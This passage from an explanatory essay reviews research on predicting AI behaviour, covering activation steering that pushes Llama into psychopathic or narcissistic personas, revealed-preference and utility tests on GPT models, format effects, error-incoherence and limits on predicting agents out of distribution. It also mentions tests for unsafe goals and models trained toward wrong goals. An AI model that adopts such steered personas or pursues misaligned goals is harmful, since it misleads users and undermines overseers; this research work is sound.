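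The researchers combined this with activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by altering its internal activity. They compared Llama's activity when it gave answers that fit the persona with its activity when it gave the opposite answers. They then added some multiple, m, of the average difference to one layer while the model was running. According to their theory, this changes the log odds by the same amount whatever the prompt, so the full formula is

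log odds = am + b + γN<sup>1−α</sup>

In the example, steering that adds 2 to the log odds would reduce the number of examples needed for a 50% chance from 16 to 4. The effect was close to this pattern for moderate values of m, but with very strong steering the model's answers became no better than chance.

For each persona, the researchers fitted four numbers to Llama's average answers at 29 steering strengths and 25 prompt lengths. They repeatedly left out two or three neighbouring strengths and predicted the answers at those strengths from the rest. Across the five personas, these predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with Llama's answers. The correlation between the predicted and actual number of examples needed for a 50% chance was 0.97.

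These correlations don't show how well the law works for someone who has access only to the model's behaviour. Steering requires access to the model's internal activity, and the tests predicted results at held-out steering strengths, not at held-out prompt lengths. Even the predictions for the unsteered model relied partly on results with very slight steering. An outsider could estimate b, γ and α from short prompts and then predict behaviour on longer ones, but the researchers didn't test how accurate this would be.

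However, steering provides a stronger test of the theory. A formula with three adjustable numbers can fit many S-shaped curves, so the results from prompts alone are weak evidence that the model combines its starting tendency with evidence as Bayes' rule prescribes. Fitting 29 curves at once with only one more adjustable number is harder, so the good fit supports the claim that examples and steering both add to the same log odds.

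The formula also worked for other models. The correlation for average answers was 0.98 for Qwen-2.5-7B, 0.97 for Gemma-2-9B and 0.98 for Llama-3.1-70B, which is almost nine times as large as the main model. Predictions of the 50% point were less accurate for Qwen, with a correlation of 0.91. The larger Llama model took on the personas after only a few examples, so anyone who assumed it would need as many as the main model would have been badly wrong.

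Bigelow and colleagues also tried a task in which the model had to learn the wrong labels for financial news, such as "negative" for good news. The correlation was 0.96 for this task and 0.87 for traits the model already tended to show, such as an interest in science. Steering had no clear effect in a few models, including Phi-4-mini.

The Llama experiments are less of a rational analysis than the urn experiments. In the urn task, the researchers calculated the complexity and accuracy of each strategy from the training set. Nobody outside Meta has the full training data for Llama, so Bigelow and colleagues had to estimate the model's starting tendency, b, from its answers. Their formula predicts how the model's behaviour should change as examples accumulate, but doesn't explain why psychopathic and narcissistic personas should start at different values of b.

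### Does success with small networks carry over to large agents?

The general pattern seems to carry over to real language models better than the numbers do. Chan and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini Nano 1, a small commercial language model from Google, to memorise certain facts, and found that this could make the model less able to learn from its prompt. This fits the idea that memory and learning from examples compete in real language models. The test shows that this competition can occur when researchers set out to produce it, but not when it will occur during ordinary training.

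Suppose developers train a shopping agent on 20 travel websites. It could learn where each website usually puts the cheapest ticket, or learn to compare prices. If remembering the positions leads to slightly fewer mistakes in training, Wurgaft and colleagues' account suggests that long training on a few websites will favour memory, while training on more websites will favour comparing prices. Both strategies would find the cheapest ticket on the familiar websites, but only comparing prices would work on a new one. An observer who knows how the developers trained the agent therefore has a reason to test it on new websites, even if it has made no mistakes so far.

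The observer would need much more to predict when the agent would switch from comparing to remembering. The urn networks had two sensible strategies, and the researchers could write both as short programs. Wurgaft and colleagues expect that their approach could easily extend to a task where others have found four strategies. A shopping agent might use thousands of partial strategies, such as trusting familiar airlines or skipping advertisements, and combine them differently on each website. Nobody could list them all, let alone compress them to measure their complexity.

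Agents are also harder to predict because their actions change what they see next. An urn network's prediction has no effect on the next ball, but an agent that clicks the wrong link sees a different page and has to choose again from there. If its errors were independent, a formula that predicts 97% of single choices correctly would get all 50 choices in a task right only 22% of the time.

Researchers could find out more by training agents on known sets of websites. They could estimate the formula's three numbers from small sets and short training runs, then predict when agents trained on larger sets would switch. They should also test the agents on websites outside the training sets. The closest existing test is the one with up to 512 urns, where the formula had the right general shape but predicted the last switches too early.

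## Are language models' choices consistent enough to follow laws?

Language models often choose consistently enough to follow a law as long as the wording and format of the question stay the same, but a small change to either can alter their choices. Consistency matters because models of bounded rationality predict an agent's choices from a goal that stays fixed from one choice to the next. If a shopping agent picks the train over the bus, the bus over the plane and the plane over the train, no fixed ranking can predict all three choices. Economists have long had a test for such contradictions.

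### Two purchases that contradict each other

Suppose a buyer has 10 dollars to spend on apples and pears. On Monday, apples cost 1 dollar and pears 2 dollars, and the buyer takes 2 apples and 4 pears. On Tuesday, apples cost 2 dollars and pears 1 dollar, and the buyer takes 4 apples and 2 pears. Each basket costs the full 10 dollars on the day it is bought. But Tuesday's basket would have cost only 8 dollars on Monday, leaving money for more fruit, and the same is true of Monday's basket on Tuesday. If the buyer always prefers more fruit to less, Monday's choice implies that the buyer prefers Monday's basket to Tuesday's, and Tuesday's choice implies the opposite.

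Economists call this a revealed-preference test, because it infers preferences from purchases. A contradiction can also run through a chain of purchases, like the one with the train, the bus and the plane. The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that purchases without any such contradiction fit some utility function, which scores each basket by how much the buyer likes it.

Someone who knows that a buyer is consistent can make predictions without knowing the buyer's tastes. Suppose an observer has seen only Monday's purchase. On Tuesday the buyer can afford Monday's basket with 2 dollars to spare, so a consistent buyer will choose something better. Anything better must have cost more than 10 dollars on Monday, or the buyer would have bought it then. The buyer will therefore take fewer than 3⅓ of the 5 apples that 10 dollars could buy, which rules out a third of the possible purchases.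 Each further purchase observed may rule out more.

Afriat also proposed the critical cost efficiency index, which measures how serious the contradictions are. A rejected basket counts as worse only if it cost less than a set fraction of what the buyer spent, and the index is the highest fraction that leaves no contradictions. In the example, a fraction of 0.9 sets the limit at 9 dollars, so the 8-dollar baskets still count and the contradiction remains. The contradiction disappears when the fraction falls to 0.8, so the index is 0.8. A buyer with no contradictions scores 1.

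*Revealed Rationality* (2026) points out that a score of 1 doesn't guarantee consistency, because the index can miss a contradiction if a rejected basket cost exactly as much as the chosen one. Suppose apples and pears each cost 1 dollar, and a buyer spends 4 dollars on 2 of each instead of 3 apples and 1 pear. Apples then rise to 2 dollars, and the buyer spends 7 dollars on 3 apples and 1 pear, although 2 of each would have cost 6 dollars. These choices conflict, but lowering the fraction even slightly below 1 removes the conflict, so the index is still 1.

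### How GPT-3.5 spent its points

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, gave this test to GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. In each task, the model divided 100 points between two goods at given prices. The goods were two risky investments, money today and money in a month, a payment to itself and one to a stranger, or meat and tomatoes. The researchers scored each set of 25 tasks and repeated every set 100 times. They also gave the tasks to 347 people in the United States.

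To check that the test was hard enough to be informative, they simulated buyers who chose at random, and 99.9% of these buyers contradicted themselves. GPT-3.5 had no contradictions in 81 to 95 of the 100 sets, depending on the goods, and its average scores were higher than people's. The researchers then changed how the prompt gave the prices, from "1 point = X units" to "Y points = 1 unit", which left the available choices exactly the same. In another version, the model had to pick one of 11 ready-made combinations. The average scores were:

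| Goods | People, original wording | GPT-3.5, original wording | GPT-3.5, reworded prices | GPT-3.5, 11 combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky investments | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Money now or later | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Payments to self or stranger | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Meat and tomatoes | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

These changes also made people less consistent, but the effect was smaller. With the original wording, GPT-3.5 reliably bought less of a good when its price rose. With the reworded prices, it hardly responded to the prices of the investments, and in the task with the stranger it tended to buy more of whichever good was more expensive. By contrast, making the model's output more random hardly affected its scores, and neither did telling it to act as someone of a particular age, sex or level of education.

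Chen and colleagues' estimates of GPT-3.5's tastes may explain why the wording mattered so much. The estimates were almost the same in all four tasks, so the model traded meat against tomatoes in the same way as it traded its own payment against a stranger's. People's tastes varied much more from task to task. The model's estimates are also close to those of a buyer who divides the points in proportion to how much of each good a point buys. If a point buys 2 units of meat or 1 unit of tomatoes, this buyer spends two-thirds of the points on meat. Such a buyer passes the test perfectly while ignoring what the goods are. If GPT-3.5 followed a rule like this, its high scores came from handling the numbers in the prompt consistently, and it is less surprising that the scores fell when the numbers took another form.

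Chen and colleagues didn't investigate the mechanism, but suggested that the model might fall back on familiar phrases such as "50-50 split" when the wording was unusual. This can't be the whole explanation, because a buyer who always splits the points equally passes the test perfectly.

GPT-3.5 is now a very old model, and its scores are weak evidence about current ones. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that the results of revealed-preference tests on language models depend on the prompt, the model, its version and the kind of choice. It also notes that the theory assumes a single agent choosing from explicit budgets. A chatbot that plays different characters may not meet this assumption, since a miser and a spendthrift can each buy consistently while their combined purchases are inconsistent. *Revealed Rationality* therefore recommends that researchers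 keep the model in one role for each batch of questions and test for consistency within that role.

The test also works for choices that don't involve prices. *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (2024) applies it to moral questions by giving models the same survey many times with different but overlapping sets of permitted answers. A model's choices are inconsistent if it picks one answer over another in one round and reverses that choice in a later round where both were available.

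### Fitting a utility function to a language model

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested a much wider range of preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed pairs of these outcomes to 23 language models, asked which state of the world the model would prefer, and told it to answer with only "A" or "B". They collected 20 answers for each pair, ten in each order. To limit the number of queries, by default they tested only about 9,000 of the 124,750 possible pairs, which a program selected to be as informative as possible.

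They then fitted a model that goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It gives each outcome an average utility, μ, and lets the utility vary randomly around this average with variance σ². The probability that a language model prefers x to y is

P(x over y) = Φ[(μ<sub>x</sub> − μ<sub>y</sub>) / √(σ<sub>x</sub>² + σ<sub>y</sub>²)]

where Φ turns the result into a probability using the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The formula is a close relative of the Boltzmann one but makes a different assumption about the random errors.

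Suppose every outcome has a variance of 0.5, so the square root is always 1. If the parrot's average utility is 1 higher than a coffee mug's, the model should choose the parrot 84% of the time. If the mug's is 1 higher than a parking ticket's, the model should choose the mug over the ticket 84% of the time. The parrot's average utility is then 2 higher than the ticket's, and the formula predicts that the model will choose the parrot over the ticket 98% of the time, even if nobody has tested this pair. A language model without a stable ranking would often make choices that don't match such predictions.

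Mazeika and colleagues tested the utilities on pairs of outcomes that they hadn't used to fit them. GPT-4o's utilities predicted which outcome it preferred in 92.0% of these pairs, while utilities fitted to a program that answered "A" or "B" at random were right 50.3% of the time. They also looked for cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. If a model chose at random for each pair, a quarter of all groups of three outcomes would form a cycle. For the largest language models, the rate was below 1%.

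The researchers claimed that coherence "emerges with scale", because models that scored higher on a general knowledge test had preferences that fitted a utility function better, with a correlation of about 0.76 across models. However, a weak model's preferences may fit badly partly because it doesn't understand the outcomes it has to compare. The trend therefore shows that more capable models give more orderly answers to these questions, but not that they have acquired values of their own. It also doesn't show that a model will act to bring about an outcome it prefers on a questionnaire.

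The result is still impressive for prediction, because 500 averages and 500 variances can predict the answers to more than a hundred thousand questions, most of which nobody has asked the model. Dennett required a real pattern to allow this kind of compression.

### Does the format create the preference?

The most disputed result in *Utility Engineering* concerns the value of human lives. Mazeika and colleagues estimated the utility of saving different numbers of people from each country, and fitted a curve of the form

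U(N) = a ln N + b

where N is the number of people saved. They then worked out what numbers from two countries would have the same utility, and concluded that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

A ratio of ten to one can come from a weak preference. If a is 0.2 for both countries and the square root in Thurstone's formula is 1, a ratio of ten requires a difference in utility of only 0.2 × ln 10, or 0.46, between equal numbers of Japanese and American lives. The model would then choose to save the Japanese group 68% of the time. If a were 1, the same ratio would mean choosing the Japanese group 99% of the time. The ratio therefore depends on how much the number of lives affects the model's choice, as well as how much the country does.

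Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that GPT-4o had ranked the countries only because it had to choose. They asked it to compare lives from the same 11 countries on a four-point scale with no neutral option, and it again favoured some countries over others. When they added "No preference" as a midpoint, GPT-4o chose it for every pair of countries. They measured average ratings and didn't recalculate the exchange rates, but if GPT-4o has no preference between the countries, there is no exchange rate to explain.

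This result doesn't make the forced choices meaningless, because a model can lean consistently in one direction and still report no preference, much as GPT-4 cautioned against stereotypes but followed them when pairing words with names. The better format for prediction is the one closer to the situation the observer cares about. Forced choices are probably the better guide if an agent has to give the last hospital bed to one of two patients, but the version with a neutral option is more relevant if the agent can pass the decision to a doctor. Neither experiment put GPT-4o in such a situation.

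Khan and colleagues found that other details of format also mattered. They gave five leading models 180 survey questions about values and sometimes reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for an option's number instead of its text. These changes often shifted the models' answers by more than people's survey answers typically differ between countries. In another experiment, the models compared job applicants' cover letters written to reflect opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. Asking the models to give reasons before their ratings significantly changed their preferences on three of the six values tested. So did asking them to judge as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach, although all three should agree about what makes a good letter.

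Mazeika and colleagues had found much more stability in their own checks. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, changed the phrasing and the option labels, and placed the questions after long passages about software. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stayed highly correlated across these changes. Part of the disagreement comes from what each team changed, since Mazeika and colleagues always kept the forced choice between two outcomes. Their measure was also less sensitive to changes in close decisions. If the outcomes range from a coffee mug to a major scientific discovery, the overall ranking can stay almost the same even when the model's choices reverse for many nearly equal pairs.

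The order of the options raises a similar problem. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o chose "A" whether 3,000 dollars or a car came first. It chose the money in both orders when the sum was 10,000 dollars, and the car in both orders when the sum was 1,000 dollars. They concluded that GPT-4o picks "A" to express indifference when it has to choose. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, tended to pick "B" in such cases. In support of this interpretation, they showed that utilities predicted the models' preferences better after the researchers averaged the answers over both orders.

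The order effect disappeared when one option was clearly better, which is a good reply to the objection that order effects prove models have no preferences. But the improved fit after averaging over both orders doesn't show that the model uses "A" to express anything. A slight habit of picking "A" would produce the same results, because it would decide only close cases and averaging would cancel it out.

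Averaging also removes the effect of order, which a forecaster needs to know because a user gives the model the options in only one order. The averaged utilities imply that GPT-4o has a 50% chance of choosing the car over 3,000 dollars, but it will almost certainly choose whichever comes first. A law that includes both the utilities and the habit of choosing the first option would predict this choice correctly. Similarly, the order of tickets on a website might determine which of two almost equally good tickets the shopping agent chooses.

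### Guessing two-thirds of the average

One way to predict a language model would be to assume that it shares the many limits on reasoning that psychologists and economists have documented in humans. A game called the beauty contest, or Guess the Number, can test this assumption. Each player picks a whole number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If the others pick at random, their average will be about 50, so a player should pick 33. If the others all reason this way and pick 33, the player should pick 22, and so on down to 0. A player's number therefore suggests how many steps of reasoning the player has done.

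In *Strategizing with AI* (*Journal of Economic Behavior and Organization*), Iuliia Alekseenko, Dmitry Dagaev, Sofiia Paklina and Petr Parshakov gave five language models 16 versions of the game. According to *Scientists reveal the alien logic of AI* (Dolan, 2026), they collected 50 responses from each model for each version and compared them with earlier experiments on people. When the target was two-thirds of the average, people picked 36.73 on average, while the models' averages ranged from 2.80 to 22.24. People's average was less than one step of reasoning below 50, and the models' averages were about two to seven steps below it.

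An observer who assumed that the models would reason as far as people do would therefore have predicted much higher numbers than the models picked. But the idea of a limited number of steps may still be useful if the observer measures how many steps each model takes. When the target was half the average, Claude Sonnet 4 picked 12.72 on average, which corresponds to about two steps, and Llama 4 Maverick picked 2.00, which corresponds to between four and five. Among Llama models ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion weights, the smallest picked numbers as high as people's or higher, and the largest came much closer to zero. Like people, the models also picked higher numbers when the target depended on the highest number instead of the average.

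More steps of reasoning don't always make a better player. Against people whose average was about 27, the winning number would be close to 13.5, so Claude would have done well and Llama would have chosen a number that was far too low. The best number depends on how far the others reason, so a player who assumes everyone is perfectly rational will choose the wrong one.

In the two-player version of the game, 0 can never lose. Two-thirds of the average is below the midpoint between the two numbers, so the lower number is always closer. The models picked low numbers in this version too, but Dolan reports that none of them explained this fact correctly in its written reasoning. They discussed what the other player would probably do. The game is well known, so a model may also have learned from its training text that low numbers are good, without working through the steps. It would be very risky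 to infer a general depth of reasoning from these results and use it to predict an unfamiliar negotiation.

The same models could also imitate weaker players. When the prompt described the player as angry or bad at careful reflection, the models picked higher numbers, as people with these traits do. The measured number of steps therefore depends on both the role the prompt assigns and the limits of the network.

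### Consistent and inconsistent mistakes

A model's average behaviour may follow a law closely even though its separate attempts at the same task differ. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied these differences by dividing a model's errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the difference between a model's average answer and the correct one, and variance measures how much its individual answers differ from their average. Error-incoherence is the share of the total error that comes from variance. It is 0 for a model that always gives the same wrong answer and 1 for a model whose answers scatter evenly around the right one. For a set of questions, the researchers divided the sum of the variances by the sum of the errors.

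Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question 30 times and any wrong answers are all the same. One of the researchers' versions of the measure treats each answer as a list with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for the others, then adds up the squared differences. It gives these results:

| Right answers out of 30 | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |
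| 3 | 1.62 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| 15 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 27 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.90 |

The model with 27 right answers has a much higher error-incoherence than the one with 3, even though it is more reliable and both have the same variance. A high value means that a model's mistakes are inconsistent with its usual answer, but it doesn't measure how many mistakes the model makes. Hägele and colleagues used a version based on the logarithms of probabilities for their main multiple-choice results, but found the same general patterns with the squared version.

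They tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Qwen3, Alibaba's family of open models. The tasks included science and general knowledge questions, software problems from the SWE-bench benchmark, and questions designed to reveal unsafe goals. They collected at least 30 attempts per question unless they noted otherwise. For the software problems, they recorded which automatic tests each attempt passed, so a model had high bias if it broke the same feature every time and high variance if it broke a different one each time.

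Error-incoherence rose as the model reasoned for longer or took more actions. Hard questions might explain this by causing both long reasoning and inconsistent answers. To separate the effect of length from that of difficulty, Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each question at that question's median length. The longer attempts were substantially more incoherent than the shorter ones but about as accurate.

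By contrast, telling a model to reason for longer improved accuracy, and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. Long reasoning is therefore probably not harmful in itself. An unusually long attempt may instead be a sign that the model's reasoning has gone wrong, in which case anyone who can see the length could use it as a warning.

The effect of model size on consistency depended on the difficulty of the question. Hägele and colleagues sorted general knowledge questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. Larger models made fewer mistakes on every group of questions. Their remaining mistakes were more consistent on the easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest, where bias fell faster than variance, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. In a separate experiment, they trained small networks to imitate a program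 that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks got closer to the right point on average, but the variation between their attempts shrank more slowly.

Averaging several attempts reduces variance without changing bias. With o4-mini, the variance fell in proportion to the number of attempts averaged, as expected. For the model in the table with 27 right answers, averaging nine attempts would cut the variance from 0.18 to 0.02, which equals its squared bias, and error-incoherence would fall from 0.90 to 0.50. Averaging works for exam questions, but an agent that has already sent a payment or deleted a file can't undo that action to make more attempts and average them.

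Hägele and colleagues concluded that advanced AI's failures at complex tasks are likely to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their experiments give this some support, but they used tasks with clear correct answers, and the researchers didn't think the training goals for these tasks were seriously wrong. They acknowledged that if developers train a model towards the wrong goal, bias could come to dominate its errors as it improves. The models also date from 2025, and the trend on the hardest tasks is the least certain, so it would be unwise to extend that trend far beyond these models.

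### Fewer mistakes, but less consistent ones

*Utility Engineering* reports that larger models are more coherent, and *The Hot Mess of AI* reports that they sometimes aren't. Both can be true because the researchers measured different things. Mazeika and colleagues measured how many of a model's preferences fitted a single ranking, while Hägele and colleagues measured the share of its error that came from inconsistency, or variance. That share can rise while total variance falls. Suppose a small model has a total error of 40, of which 30% is variance, and a large model has a total error of 10, of which 60% is variance. The share is twice as high in the large model, but its variance is 6 rather than 12.

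The two teams also treated repeated answers differently. If a model chose the parrot over the mug in 14 of 20 answers, Mazeika and colleagues counted the parrot as preferred when they tested the accuracy of the fitted utilities. If those utilities also ranked the parrot first, the other six answers didn't count as mistakes. Hägele and colleagues would have counted the same split as variance. A model can therefore have an orderly ranking on average and still be hard to predict on any one occasion.

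Finally, the tasks made very different demands on the models. Answering "A" or "B" takes a single token, but solving a software problem can take dozens of actions, and a mistake in any of them may change the rest of the attempt. Booking a journey over many web pages is much more like the software tasks, so an agent's orderly answers about trains and buses are weak evidence that it will book the journey the same way twice.

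But choices that look random can still have predictable frequencies, as coin tosses do. Thurstone's formula predicts how often a model will choose the parrot, and Bigelow and colleagues' law predicted how often Llama would take on a persona, though neither predicts what the model will do on a given occasion. Measuring a frequency accurately takes many trials. If a shopping agent buys the right ticket in 27 of 30 trials, its true success rate could plausibly be from 74% to 97%. If it succeeds in 900 of 1,000, the range narrows to 88% to 92%, provided the trials are independent and the conditions stay the same. A travel company that makes thousands of bookings can then estimate quite well how many refunds it will have to pay, but a traveller buying one non-refundable ticket learns only that the agent has about a one in ten chance of buying the wrong one.

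## What can past behaviour show about behaviour in a changed environment?

An observer can sometimes use an agent's past behaviour to rule out some of what it might do in a changed environment. Often the observer can rule out nothing, even with unlimited data about a perfectly rational agent. Economists met an early version of this problem when they used past data to predict the effects of new policies. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, Robert Lucas (1976) argued that the statistical models of the time could forecast the next few months well and still be useless for comparing policies, because people's choices depend on their expectations, which a new policy can change.

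One of Lucas's examples was a tax credit that refunds part of the price of new equipment. Suppose a machine costs 1,000 dollars and loses 15% of its value in a year, and the firm could earn 14% on its money elsewhere. Using the machine for a year costs the firm 150 dollars in lost value and 140 in lost interest, or 290 in total. A permanent 10% credit reduces this cost by a tenth, to 261 dollars. If the credit lasts only one year, the firm pays 900 dollars for a machine that will be worth 850 a year later, when new machines are back at full price. The cost is 50 dollars in lost value and 126 in lost interest, or 176 in total. The temporary credit saves the firm 114 dollars instead of 29, so it is a much stronger reason to buy now.

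Economists had estimated the effect of investment tax credits by treating them as permanent. Lucas calculated that if a credit was typically absent for five years and then available for one, its effect on investment would be about 4.5 times as large as this method implied. If it came and went every year, the effect would be about seven times as large.

Lucas made a similar argument about inflation. In past data, high inflation went with high output and low unemployment, which suggested that a government could raise output by accepting more inflation. But in Lucas's model, firms produce more only when prices rise faster than they expected, because they mistake part of the general rise for a rise in the price of their own goods. If firms expect 2% inflation and raise output by half a percent for every point above that, inflation of 4% raises output by 1%. If the government keeps inflation at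 4%, firms will come to expect it and output will return to normal.

According to the philosopher James Woodward, a useful generalisation stays true when someone intervenes to change the conditions it mentions, a property called invariance under intervention. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down doesn't cause one. Invariance comes in degrees, since a law may hold under some interventions and fail under others.

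Suppose an agent always buys plane tickets on Tuesdays because they are cheapest then. If the airlines move their sales to Thursdays, the law "it buys on Tuesdays" may fail, while "it buys when it expects the lowest price" still holds. Lucas's argument is therefore a reason to prefer laws about goals and beliefs to laws about habits. But Lucas was writing about people, who notice changes and adapt. An agent whose weights no longer change may never learn of the new sales and may go on buying on Tuesdays. To use the law about expected prices, an observer has to know what the agent will expect after the change.

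### An ideal agent and an ideal observer

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, worked out how much an observer could infer in very favourable circumstances. They made three assumptions:

1. The agent behaves as if it has a world model, which represents how actions lead to outcomes, and it always makes the decision with the highest expected utility in that model.
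2. The world model is accurate about the effects of every decision in the training environment. They call such an agent grounded.
3. The observer has unlimited data on the agent's circumstances, its decisions and their results, including the utility of each result, but can't see the world model.

The third assumption removes most of the problem of separating an agent's goals from its limits, because the observer knows the goal and takes the agent to be fully rational. The observer still does not know what the agent believes about conditions it has not encountered.

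The world model is a structural causal model, a set of rules that each determine one variable's value from other variables and hidden factors. An intervention replaces one variable's rule with a fixed value and leaves the other rules unchanged, so those rules are invariant in Woodward's sense. Bellot and colleagues use the model only to describe behaviour and make no claim about how the agent works inside.

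Utility ranges from 0 to 1. The agent's preference gap between two decisions is the expected utility of the first minus that of the second under the agent's world model, so it lies between −1 and 1. An observer can rule out a decision if some alternative has a positive gap over it in every world model that fits the data. An agent is weakly predictable in a new situation if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one.

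### Two models of the same patients

In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, and tries to maximise the share of patients who recover. Recovery also depends on blood pressure, which has two levels, 0 and 1. Patients come in five equally common types, but nobody can tell which type a patient is. The hospital then wants to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at 1.

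The table gives the results in training and what two different world models imply for the new patients. A 1 means that the patient recovers, and each pair gives the result of treatment 0 first and treatment 1 second:

| Patient type | Blood pressure in training | Results in training | New patients, model A | New patients, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
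| 3 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **Recovery rate** | | **0.4, 0.6** | **0.2, 0.8** | **0.8, 0.4** |

Both models fit the training data perfectly, and under both, treatment 1 has the higher recovery rate in training. When blood pressure is fixed at 1, the recovery rate under model A is 0.8 with treatment 1 and 0.2 with treatment 0. Under model B, it is 0.4 with treatment 1 and 0.8 with treatment 0, so treatment 0 is better. An observer who has seen only the AI's behaviour in training can't tell which model it has, and so can't predict which treatment it will choose when blood pressure is fixed.

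The two models agree about types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure was already 1. They disagree about the other three types, which make up 60% of patients, because the drug changes these patients' blood pressure to 1 and nobody has seen how they respond to treatment at that level.

To find the lowest possible preference gap for treatment 1 over treatment 0, the observer assumes these unknown results are as unfavourable to treatment 1 as possible. Treatment 1 then works only for types 1 and 4, which gives a recovery rate of 0.4. Treatment 0 works for type 4 and all the unknown cases, which gives a rate of 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. The lowest gap is therefore 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, which is the gap in model B.

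The lowest gap for treatment 0 over treatment 1 comes from filling in the unknown results the other way. Treatment 0 then works for 0.2 of patients and treatment 1 for all of them, so the gap is −0.8. Since both lower bounds are negative, each treatment is worse than the other in some world model that fits the data. The observer can't rule out either treatment, so the AI isn't even weakly predictable.

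### When the data rule something out

Bellot and colleagues' first theorem gives the exact condition for ruling out a decision when the observer knows which variables an intervention will fix, and at what values. For each decision d, the observer needs three numbers from the training environment:

- q<sub>d</sub> is the share of cases in which those variables already had their new values and the agent saw the same context, meaning the same information about the case.
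- m<sub>d</sub> is the average utility of the decision in those cases.
- r<sub>d</sub> is the share of cases in which the variables had other values.

The lowest and highest expected utility that the agent could assign to the decision are then

L(d) = m<sub>d</sub>q<sub>d</sub> / (q<sub>d</sub> + r<sub>d</sub>)

H(d) = (m<sub>d</sub>q<sub>d</sub> + r<sub>d</sub>) / (q<sub>d</sub> + r<sub>d</sub>)

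L(d) assumes that decision d would fail in every case the data leave open, and H(d) assumes that it would succeed in all of them. The observer can rule out a decision d* if L(d) is greater than H(d*) for some other decision d. Otherwise, for every other decision d, some world model fits all the data and doesn't make d better than d*. Collecting more data from the same environment therefore can't help the observer rule out d*.

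In the medical example, the AI sees no information about individual patients, so q is 0.4 and r is 0.6 for both treatments. Treatment 1 worked for all the patients whose blood pressure was already 1, and treatment 0 worked for half of them. The range from L to H is 0.4 to 1.0 for treatment 1, and 0.2 to 0.8 for treatment 0. The ranges overlap, so neither treatment can be ruled out.

If the recovery rates stay the same but more of the training patients have a blood pressure of 1, the ranges shrink. Once the share of such patients exceeds two-thirds, the ranges no longer overlap and the observer can predict that the AI will choose treatment 1. If treatment 1 had worked for only 60% of these patients instead of 100%, and treatment 2 still for 50%, the share would have to exceed 91%. The theorem therefore allows confident predictions mainly when a condition that was already common in training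 becomes universal.

Information about individual cases can make prediction harder. Suppose 90% of the training patients have a blood pressure of 1, but only 5% of all patients have both that blood pressure and a slow pulse. The AI has to treat a new patient with a slow pulse. Changing blood pressure might also slow the pulse of the other 10%, so they may now belong to the same context as the 5%. A treatment that had always worked for the 5% would have an L of 0.05/0.15, or 0.33. One that had always failed would have an H of 0.10/0.15, or 0.67, so the observer couldn't rule it out.

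But an observer who can't rule out a decision may still have good reason to think it unlikely. Bellot and colleagues count every world model that fits, however strange, and mention the lack of probabilities as a possible limitation. Suppose an observer of the original medical AI treats every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely for each treatment in the 60% of unknown cases. Treatment 1 then has a 78% probability of being the better treatment. This figure depends on an assumption about the unknown cases that the observer can't check against the data, but a hospital might find it more useful than knowing only that both treatments remain possible.

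### More environments and unknown changes

The second theorem covers an agent that is grounded in several environments. Suppose the new patients will have their blood pressure fixed at 1 and will all follow a low-salt diet. In the original environment, 40% of patients have that blood pressure and 80% of those follow the diet, so only 32% of cases match the new conditions. In a second training environment, a drug already fixes everyone's blood pressure at 1 and 80% follow the diet, so 80% of cases match. If treatment 1 works for 90% of the matching patients and treatment 0 for 20%, the lowest possible preference gap for treatment 1 is −0.46 with data from the original environment and 0.36 with data from the second. The observer can therefore rule out treatment 0 using the second environment's data.

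Each environment gives its own bounds on what the agent can believe, and the observer can use the tightest, so adding an environment never loosens the combined bounds. The benefit comes from environments that fix some of the variables the new situation will fix, because they leave fewer possible cases. The agent must also have learned from the added environment. If only the observer has seen it, the agent's world model may still be wrong about it.

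The third theorem covers an unknown kind of change. Suppose the AI learns that blood pressure will work differently in the new patients, but neither it nor the observer knows how. Whatever the training data, the observer then can't rule out any preference gap from −1 to 1. When the drug fixed everyone's blood pressure at 1, the results for the 40% of patients who already had that level still applied. But an unknown change might give every patient the level they didn't have before, and the data don't show how they would respond at that level.

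Lucas had reached a similar conclusion about people. He wrote that outsiders can predict people's responses only when the outsiders and the people "share a common view of the nature of the shocks". He therefore thought economists had some hope of predicting the effects of a clearly announced rule, but not the effects of a series of unexplained decisions.

The theorem concerns an agent whose input shows that something has changed. If the AI's input is the same as before, it will go on choosing treatment 1. Its behaviour is then easy to predict, although its choice may be bad for the patients.

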